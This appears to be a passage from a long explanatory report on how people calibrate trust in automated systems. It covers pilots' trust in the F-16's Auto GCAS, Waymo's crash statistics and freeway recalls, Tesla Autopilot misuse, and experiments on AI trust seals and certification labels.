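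However, the saves alone don't show how often the system fails. Even if Auto GCAS had faced only 12 emergencies and succeeded in all of them, the calculation used for the Therac-25 would rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The 98% figure depends on an analysis of past crashes, supported by flight tests. Estimating the failure rate from service would also require counting every crash the system failed to prevent while it was on. Pilots who hear mainly about saves may therefore reach the right conclusion even though their sample is biased.

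Rumours can also make pilots trust a system too little. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with a different system, partly because of similar names and acronyms. Unlike these rumours, the student's save came with a recording and an official account that other pilots could check.

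### How much of the trust came from colleagues' accounts

In the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, yet Lyons described trust as universal. If that description is accurate, pilots could trust the system without experiencing an activation themselves. Most never would, and they relied on colleagues' accounts instead. Laboratory studies like those with the pasteurising plant cannot easily show this kind of trust, because each participant has dozens of chances to see how a machine performs.

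Those accounts were one influence among several. Over the same three years, the share of pilots who had experienced an activation more than tripled. Instructors added Auto GCAS to the training curriculum, and pilots practised with a related function that recovers the aircraft automatically when the pilot requests it. Many therefore knew what the pull-up felt like without ever having needed it. They also saw the chevrons during ground-attack training. Comparing pilots with similar experience and training who had and had not seen the student's video would separate these influences better.

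The samples also became smaller each year. If pilots who disliked the system were more likely to stop taking part, average trust would seem to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Lyons's summary describes trust in words and gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the change was. The pilots reported their own attitudes to researchers, some of whom worked for a laboratory that had helped develop the system. Still, interviews with more than 100 pilots a year are unusually good evidence about a safety system in daily use. They show what a trained, close-knit group thought about software with one narrow function.

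### When trust changes how pilots fly

Very high trust can still be poorly calibrated. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably. Others thought their colleagues would benefit from the system but that they were too good to need it themselves. Some pilots could therefore take more risks because they have the system, while others could turn it off.

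The chevrons were controversial. They let pilots anticipate a takeover and recover the aircraft themselves first, but they also show how close it can get to the ground before the system acts. Pilots who tested the system during its development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how operational pilots flew.

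More risk-taking would not easily cancel the system's benefit. If Auto GCAS prevents 98% of impending crashes, pilots would have to come close to crashing 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. But the 98% figure comes from crashes of pilots who flew without the system, and it may not hold for pilots who fly lower because they expect the system to save them.

The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft. F-35 pilots can draw on the F-16's saves, though these are direct evidence only about the F-16. Engineers found that the 1.5-second limit applies to any aircraft, but the software's model of the pull-up has to match how each type flies. F-35 pilots who trust the system because of the student's video are also trusting engineers to have adapted that model correctly.

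## Driverless cars: counting miles and crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now provides more than half a million rides a week. F-16 pilots could watch a video of a crash that Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, had prevented, but when a driverless car brakes for a cyclist whom a tired driver would have hit, nobody learns that it prevented a crash. The main evidence that driverless cars are safe therefore comes from comparing their crashes per mile with those of human drivers.

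Waymo's cars are Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which means they can do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. These conditions, called the car's operating domain, can include particular areas, types of road and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the domain. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, the month Waymo began offering freeway trips in the state.

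### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known estimate of how much driving a safety claim needs comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that it would take 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human rate used in this estimate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The estimate follows from the 3/*n* rule used for the Therac-25, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

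A car passes this test only if it drives all those miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. With one death, the same level of confidence requires 435 million miles in total, and with two it requires 578 million.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. The relative uncertainty in a count of *k* rare events is roughly 1.96/√*k*, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

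Regulators therefore had to let the cars onto public roads before anyone could know how safe they were compared with human drivers. RAND saw a case for allowing them early, since cars that learn from real traffic may improve faster and save more lives overall. But a crash by a car that was not quite ready could turn the public against the whole industry.

Injuries are a more practical measure than deaths because they are about 70 times as common. RAND testimony put the 2015 rates at 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the 3/*n* rule, a test against that injury rate would require fewer than four million miles without an injury.

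### What Waymo counts

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers and updates it regularly. Its crash counts come from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The company looks at three main outcomes: an injury to anyone in the crash, an airbag going off in any vehicle, and a serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and includes only driving with no human at the wheel.

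The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a driver swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits a lamp post, the crash isn't counted, even if the Waymo contributed to it. Waymo's reason is that police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so including them only on its side would be unfair. As a result, neither side's figures capture this kind of harm.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then makes two large adjustments.

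NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo scales up the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. It makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

The second adjustment is for place. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. They average three crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi service does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, human drivers on the same routes would average five, which is the fairer benchmark. Waymo weights the human rates this way, using its own miles in each small area. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot yet adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

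Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers also have to use the same unit. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate is based on how many of its vehicles crash, so the human rate must be based on crashed vehicles too. Using the number of human crashes instead would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

### The results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate crash numbers in the table are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes.

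| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes runs from about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious injuries is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and lists the crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

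Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in the benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes has the largest visible effect. Without it, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag figures need no such correction and show the same 82%, so the adjustment probably didn't create the result.

The advantage varies by place and by type of crash. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up 88 of the 183, and the published figures don't separate out those in which the Waymo was the car in front.

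### Who has checked the figures

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods that its researchers and others have published in peer-reviewed journals. It also publishes the mileage and crash data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Doing so would catch arithmetic errors, but it would still rely on the company's reports.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, reclassified the crashes that several companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says its researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with events that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while the automation was off. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

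Waymo cars driving themselves were involved in 64 of these crashes, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

The agreement is reassuring, especially because the two methods have different weaknesses. The IIHS method relies on researchers' judgement about which minor crashes people would report, while Waymo's relies on a national estimate of how many go unreported. The results varied by city, however. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

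Both analyses still rely on Waymo to report its crashes and mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Why deaths remain too rare to compare

Waymo's total now looks very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but reaching that number does not by itself show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 43% chance of two deaths or fewer over that distance. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

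Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it counts them with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that category makes a lower death rate likely, because crashes that kill people mostly resemble crashes that injure them badly. This inference would fail if driverless cars had an unusual fault that seldom caused injuries but was deadly when it did. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about familiar dangers, but it cannot reveal new ones that the software might create.

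### Closed freeway lanes

A driverless car can crash far less often than human drivers and still fail repeatedly in one kind of place. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

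Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating the software on cars it owned. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides resumed in late July.

The update did not solve the problem. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

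On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

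Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the notice. The second involved closed freeway lanes. By 30 November Waymo had no final remedy for that problem and was keeping the cars off freeways. The taxis still run on city streets, but according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV's restriction will last until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

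The DMV's order is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the company says that none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have added to its count of injury crashes even on city streets. Unlike the Therac-20's blown fuses, these harmless failures led to action before anyone was hurt. Waymo recorded them, and the regulator stepped in.

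An average crash rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose a driverless car has 90% fewer crashes than human drivers on 99% of its miles but 20 times as many on the remaining 1%. Its overall crash rate is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.3 times the human rate. The company could truthfully advertise 70% fewer crashes, even though people working on the roads where the car fails would be in far more danger from it than from human drivers.

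The incidents also came in clusters, with all 13 entries in April and May happening on three days. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure. A faulty update could also reach thousands of cars at once. RAND's calculation treats each mile as an independent trial, so it would overstate what a clean record proves about a fleet like this.

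Earlier recalls also involved situations that most human drivers know how to handle but that are too rare to affect the average much. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns an empty Waymo that encountered a flooded road in April 2026.

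In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem with the average. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the recorded miles belong to versions no longer on the road. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because the service has grown so fast, and that it assesses each new version separately before release. The first point is fair, but even recent miles may come from several versions. The second relies on the company's internal assessment, which passengers cannot see, instead of the track record.

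Reimer argued that companies would earn more trust by being open about limitations, including the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck. A passenger doesn't need to know about closed lanes, though, as long as the company keeps its cars off freeways, because that restriction applies whether or not the passenger's trust is well calibrated. With driver assistance, the driver often has to enforce the limits.

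### Driver assistance and Tesla's Autopilot

Many cars on sale can steer within a lane and control their speed while the driver supervises, which SAE calls Level 2. Tesla introduced the best-known example, Autopilot, in 2015. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous, which weakens drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

Tesla's Autopilot relies on the driver to watch the road, and a driver who trusts it too much may stop watching. A Waymo doesn't rely on its passenger this way, so a passenger's excessive trust doesn't make it drive any worse.

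Drivers learn to make this mistake from ordinary use. Suppose a system would crash once in 10,000 miles if nobody intervened. Human drivers in the United States crash about once in 300,000 miles, according to police-reported figures cited by Waymo, so the system alone would be 30 times as dangerous. Yet a commuter who drives 10,000 miles a year has a 37% chance of getting through the year without having to prevent a crash. If engineers improve the system tenfold, that chance rises to 90%, although the system is still three times as dangerous as a human driver. As the system improves, its failures become rarer and drivers have less reason to watch for them.

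In a fatal crash in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Tesla had designed the system for roads without crossing traffic but let drivers use it elsewhere. Waymo's software, by contrast, keeps its cars within the conditions they were designed for, at least in principle.

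Seeing a failure does not always change behaviour either. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. His family told investigators he had complained that the car had previously veered towards the same barrier. He apparently knew about the fault and still relied on Autopilot where it occurred, which fits the weak link between trust and reliance found in laboratory studies.

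In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It had enough information to analyse 467 of them. In 211 of those, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The agency linked drivers' misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for what Autopilot let them do, and that the name could encourage drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that was enough.

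NHTSA could not calculate a crash rate from these numbers because it lacked comparable mileage for drivers with and without Autopilot. Tesla has published its own comparisons, in which cars using Autopilot travel much further between crashes than the average American car. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Without Waymo's adjustments for road type and place, such a comparison is weak evidence of the software's effect on safety.

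In 2019 IIHS published a survey that gave more than 2,000 people the names of five driver-assistance systems, without the manufacturers' names, and asked what was safe to do while using each one. For "Autopilot", 48% thought taking their hands off the wheel would be safe, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Autopilot did not allow hands-free driving, but one of the others, General Motors' Super Cruise, did on certain roads. The names had therefore led people to rank the two systems in the wrong order. The survey measured beliefs, not driving, and owners may learn what their system can do from the manual or the car's warnings.

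Studies of drivers suggest that people can become less attentive as they gain experience with automation. IIHS and MIT researchers lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month, and half received a Volvo that could keep itself centred in its lane. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. The sample was small, but by following the same people over time, the researchers could detect a change that a single survey would miss.

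Warnings can counteract some of this. In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention. After the first week, they let far fewer reminders escalate into stronger warnings. They had clearly learned to respond, usually by nudging the wheel, which shows that someone is there but not that they are watching the road.

### Whether riding changes people's minds

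Most Americans do not trust driverless cars and have never ridden in one. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. J.D. Power, a market research company, has found that people who have ridden in robotaxis are much more confident in them than people who have not.

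People who already trust driverless cars are more likely to book one, so high trust among riders doesn't show that riding builds trust. Starting from AAA's figure of 13%, if people who trust the cars were ten times as likely as everyone else to try a robotaxi, there would be 130 riders from the trusting group for every 87 from the rest. About 60% of riders would then trust the cars even if no one had changed their mind. A tenfold difference is plausible when people can take an ordinary taxi at a similar price.

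Comparing riders with non-riders therefore cannot show whether riding increases trust or whether people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride. A better study would question the same people before and after their first ride, and compare them with people who wanted a ride but were still waiting. Offering free rides to a random sample would be better still, because it would include people who would never have chosen to try the service.

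Even if riding raises trust, this would not show that riders judge the car's safety more accurately. If an average ride is five miles long, a Waymo has an injury crash about once in 300,000 rides, and human drivers on the same routes would have one about once in 53,000. Someone who rode every day for 50 years would take about 18,000 rides and would probably see no injury crash with either a Waymo or a human driver. Passengers can learn from riding whether the car brakes smoothly or gets stuck behind a delivery van, but to judge its safety they depend on the published crash rates and on the regulator.

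Occasionally a ride reveals a serious fault. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through the cones of a freeway construction zone. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the passenger's online account. The passenger "felt utterly helpless" but drew a fairly narrow conclusion: "These are not ready for highways." This distrust was functionally specific, in Lee and See's terms, and matched the evidence better than either a general fear of driverless cars or confidence based on the 82% figure, which does not cover freeways.

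## Trust seals and AI labels: what people do with a certificate they are shown

A trust seal is a mark that a company displays to show that someone else has checked its website, product or conduct. Companies put seals and labels where users will notice them, whereas few passengers see an aircraft's certificate or read a robotaxi's crash statistics. Most schemes are voluntary, so a seal's value as evidence depends on both which companies apply and how strictly the issuer checks them.

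### Who seeks a certificate

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which sellers know which cars are defective, or "lemons", but buyers do not. The same can happen with AI tools. Suppose half the tools on sale are good and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $20. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60. If a good tool costs $70 to provide, its maker loses money on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers then find only bad tools and pay no more than $20. Economists call this adverse selection, because the sellers who stay are the ones buyers least want to deal with.

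A certificate can keep good sellers in the market if it costs them less than it costs bad ones. Michael Spence developed this idea, known as signalling, in 1973. Suppose buyers pay $100 for a certified tool and $20 for any other. If a good tool costs $70 to make and an honest audit costs $20 per sale, its maker still earns $10. The maker of a bad tool would have to spend $90 per sale on repairs to pass the audit, which is more than the $80 the certificate adds to the price. Only makers of good tools then apply, and buyers can rely on the certificate without understanding the audit.

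If the issuer checks almost nothing and charges everyone $5, makers of bad tools will apply too. They may even apply more often than makers of good ones, because companies with a good reputation need a seal less. Certified companies can then be worse than average.

Certifiers paid by the companies they certify have a reason to be lax. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* analyses a monopoly certifier whose profit can rise and then fall as its reputation for accuracy grows. Greater accuracy attracts good sellers but sometimes drives away poor ones, who also pay fees, so the certifier may become less accurate on purpose. A second certifier reduces the problem if each seller applies to only one, but can make it worse if sellers collect several certificates.

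### The TRUSTe seal

The economist Benjamin Edelman found adverse selection among websites that displayed the privacy seal of TRUSTe, an American certification company. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as harmful downloads and unwanted email. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Since few sites had the seal, these figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to display it.

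A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. Few visitors could have learned this from experience, because almost 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy.

Some of the gap may arise because TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site can follow its privacy policy while offering harmful software. But visitors could easily take a seal from a company called TRUSTe as a more general assurance. Edelman also found that a rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements and some positive value, so the problem lay in how TRUSTe awarded its seal, not in seals in general.

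In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had deceived consumers through its seal programme. The agency said the company had missed more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

### Choosing an AI of unknown quality

Alexander Erlei, Federico Cau and four colleagues built an experiment on Akerlof's theory to study how people adopt AI when they know less about its quality than the seller does (Cau, 2026, *New paper in ACM Computer-Human Interaction (CHI) 2026*). Participants had to judge hotel reviews, either by themselves or by handing the decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how much participants could find out about each system's quality, as a regulator might by requiring companies to disclose it.

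Even partial disclosure could help people decide whether to delegate. Suppose a participant working alone is right 60% of the time, good systems are right 85% of the time, and bad ones 45%. If seven of the ten systems are bad, choosing one at random gives an expected accuracy of 57%, so the participant should work alone. If disclosure lets the participant rule out three of the bad systems, a random choice among the remaining seven gives 62%, and delegating becomes worthwhile.

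In such a market, people who refuse to use any AI may be judging the average system correctly rather than trusting it too little. They just have no way to find the good ones. A label that separated good systems from bad could increase both use and accuracy, but one that only made people more willing to delegate would leave them worse off.

### What labels did to trust

Most experiments on AI labels measure whether people trust a labelled system more, and their results conflict. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Participants chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each, read about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated both again as if the AI had received it. The label is a real scheme from the Swiss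 Digital Initiative, a foundation that paid part of the survey's costs.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that compared separate groups of participants. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI that would decide whether to invite them to an interview. Some saw a label for "trustworthy AI" and others did not. The third experiment added fictional systems for university admissions, music and television series.

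Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*), however, found that trust seals generally did not affect participants' trust in AI systems. Szymczyk and colleagues (2025) found little or no general effect either. Tausch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 520 people and a certified or formally verified robo-adviser (software that manages investments).

| Experiment | Design | Effect on trust |
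|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 people rated the same uses of AI before and after learning of a label | Up 9.1 points out of 100 for high stakes and 6.6 for low stakes |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | 128 people, with a label or without one | Up 0.95 on a seven-point scale |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second experiment | 232 people, with no label, a simple one or a detailed one | Up 2.06 with the simple label and 2.63 with the detailed one |
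| De Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 people, with a detailed label or a statement that the system had none | Up 0.79 |
| Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) | Online study of trust seals for AI | No general effect |
| Tausch and colleagues (2025) | 520 people, certified or formally verified robo-adviser | Little or no general effect |

The figures for de Almeida and colleagues are for cognitive trust, or how competent and reliable people thought the system was. The label also raised affective trust, including the belief that the system cares about the user's well-being. It is odd that a certificate would make people think a job-screening program cares about them, which suggests they responded partly to a general good impression.

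Dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings differ between people, makes the two scales comparable. The label raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations in the Swiss survey and 0.66 in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues. Chance is unlikely to explain why other studies found so little effect. Even if Tausch and colleagues had split their 520 participants into three equal groups, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups.

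The size of the effect also varied across the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues. The first two used the same simple label, fictional system and recruitment method, yet the effect on cognitive trust was more than twice as large in the second (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.36) as in the first (0.52 to 1.38). Both recruited volunteers through social media and personal messages, so the third, which used a broadly representative British sample, is the best guide to the size of the effect.

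### Why the results differ

People seem to respond to a label only if they trust whoever issued it. In the study of trust seals by Wischnewski and colleagues, trust in the AI rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports an experiment with 180 people in which how fair they thought AI-based job interviews were depended heavily on how trustworthy they found the label. This evidence is partly correlational, and people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI.

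Some of the conflict between the experiments could be due to who issued the label. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after an expert panel checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. Few real seals come with such a reassuring account. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, the government accounted for 49% of answers, a non-governmental organisation for 37% and a company for only 5%.

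In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants shown an unlabelled AI system were told that some systems had a label and this one did not, which companies seldom announce about their own products. The gap between the groups may therefore include distrust of the unlabelled system as well as extra trust in the labelled one. In the Swiss survey, participants answered questions about the label just before they rated the same AI again, so many could probably guess what the researchers expected.

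The evidence is mixed on whether labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. Scharowski and colleagues concluded that they do, and 63% of their participants said they would prefer a label for high-stakes use, compared with 22% for low-stakes use. De Almeida and colleagues found no such difference, although their participants did see the job and university systems as more consequential.

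A ceiling effect may explain the larger gain for high stakes in the Swiss survey, since people who already give a high rating have little room to raise it. Before participants saw the label, average trust was 49.4 for high stakes and 66.7 for low stakes, which left 50.6 and 33.3 points of room. The label closed 18% of that gap for high stakes and 20% for low stakes, so by this measure it worked about equally well in both. A ceiling could also hide a label's effect on a product that people already trust, such as a well-known bank's robo-adviser.

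Being reassured by a label is different from understanding it. In the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the detailed label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI and raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the simple one, although the list contained no evidence of how well MyJob judged applicants. In interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, 11 of 12 people had understood the Digital Trust Label's "security" category as intended, but only two had understood "fair user interaction" as intended.

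Verification is particularly hard to explain to users. The participants in *In seal we trust?* understood verification seals least but wanted verification most. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input the proof covers. For a robo-adviser, the property might be that it never puts more than 10% of a client's money into one company. A valid proof rules out even rare violations that testing could miss, but it does not show that the robo-adviser invests well. A client unfamiliar with formal verification may also see little difference between "formally verified" and "checked". Such a client has no reason to find a proof more convincing than weaker evidence, which is consistent with the small effect Tausch and colleagues found in their experiment.

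### When more trust is better calibrated

All these experiments measured trust without varying how well the system performed. They can show that a label makes people more trusting, but not whether the extra trust is deserved. That depends on whether better systems are more likely to get the label.

The table compares three ways an issuer might award a label to 100 hypothetical AI systems, of which 50 are right 95% of the time and 50 are right 60% of the time.

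| The issuer gives the label to | Labelled systems | Their average accuracy | Unlabelled systems | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good systems | 45 good, 5 bad | 91.5% | 5 good, 45 bad | 63.5% |
| Good and bad systems equally | 25 good, 25 bad | 77.5% | 25 good, 25 bad | 77.5% |
| More bad systems than good | 15 good, 30 bad | 71.7% | 35 good, 20 bad | 82.3% |

Someone who cannot tell the systems apart should expect 77.5% accuracy from each. If a label raises that expectation to 87.5%, their trust becomes more accurate only if the issuer favours good systems. If the issuer favours bad ones, as the example of TRUSTe's applicants suggests can happen, their trust becomes less accurate. Even a label that favours good systems can cause over-trust if it persuades people that every labelled system is right 99% of the time.

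Labels can also change trust in systems that don't have them. De Almeida and colleagues asked each participant in their third experiment about two systems. People who also saw a labelled system were less willing to use an unlabelled one, and rated its competence at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among people who saw no labelled system. This loss of trust would be justified if good systems nearly always had labels. But in a young voluntary scheme, most unlabelled systems may lack a label only because their companies have not applied.

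The Digital Trust Label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The "reliability" criteria include keeping the service running, which differs from how often an AI's answers are right. Some interviewees noticed that the label lacked accuracy figures and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend adding performance measures to labels or publishing them alongside the labels.

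A certificate can be useful even when users are shown an accuracy figure, because they may not know what level of accuracy is good enough. *Certifications and Reputation* distinguishes uncertainty about what someone can do from uncertainty about whether that meets the desired standard. If a skin-cancer app detects 85% of melanomas, a layperson may not know whether that rate is good or dangerously low. A certificate from a competent medical body could resolve that uncertainty, as long as the body had set a sensible minimum and tested the app against it.

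With a simple label, users also cannot tell a system that failed the audit from one that nobody has audited. Grades or colours would let an issuer warn people about poor systems as well as recommend good ones. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) considers data security and privacy labels meant to do both. Companies would be unlikely to display a bad grade voluntarily, so such labels would probably have to be compulsory.

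### When a certified system performs badly

*Certified But Imperfect* (2026), by Magdalena Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann, Annika Ridder and Nicole Krämer, examines how certification and performance jointly affect users' judgements, according to RC Trust's *Newsletter 2026_02* (2026). OwnYourAI's consultancy summary, also titled *Certified But Imperfect*, gives the main results. The 644 participants used an AI that identified bacterial infestations. The study varied whether they believed the AI was certified and whether it worked reliably. The researchers measured trust and vigilance, or how alert people were to possible mistakes, before and after use.

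Before anyone had used the AI, a certificate raised average trust by about a third of a point (3.53 with one, 3.19 without) and lowered vigilance by a fifth of a point (3.67 with one, 3.87 without). OwnYourAI reports the difference in trust as a 10.7% increase, but that percentage depends on where the rating scale starts, so the difference in points is clearer. If the lowest possible rating were 1, the same difference would be a 16% increase above the bottom of the scale.

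After people had used the AI, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance. The certificate no longer had a direct effect on either.

A certificate's influence should shrink as people gain experience with a system. Suppose two people are about to use an AI that is right 60% of the time. One sees a certificate and expects 90% accuracy, while the other sees none and expects 70%. Each holds this belief as firmly as if they had already watched the AI handle 20 cases. After 20 real cases, of which the AI gets 12 right, the first person's estimate is (18 + 12) ÷ 40, or 75%, and the second person's is (14 + 12) ÷ 40, or 65%. After 100 cases the estimates are 65% and 62%, so the certificate's effect has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 3.

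People who learned in this way would never trust an unreliable system less because it had been certified. In the experiment, however, users felt that an unreliable AI fell further short of their expectations when it was certified, and this disappointment was associated with lower trust. The evidence that disappointment lowers trust is weaker than the evidence that reliability raises it, because the researchers could vary the certificate and the AI's performance but not the disappointment.

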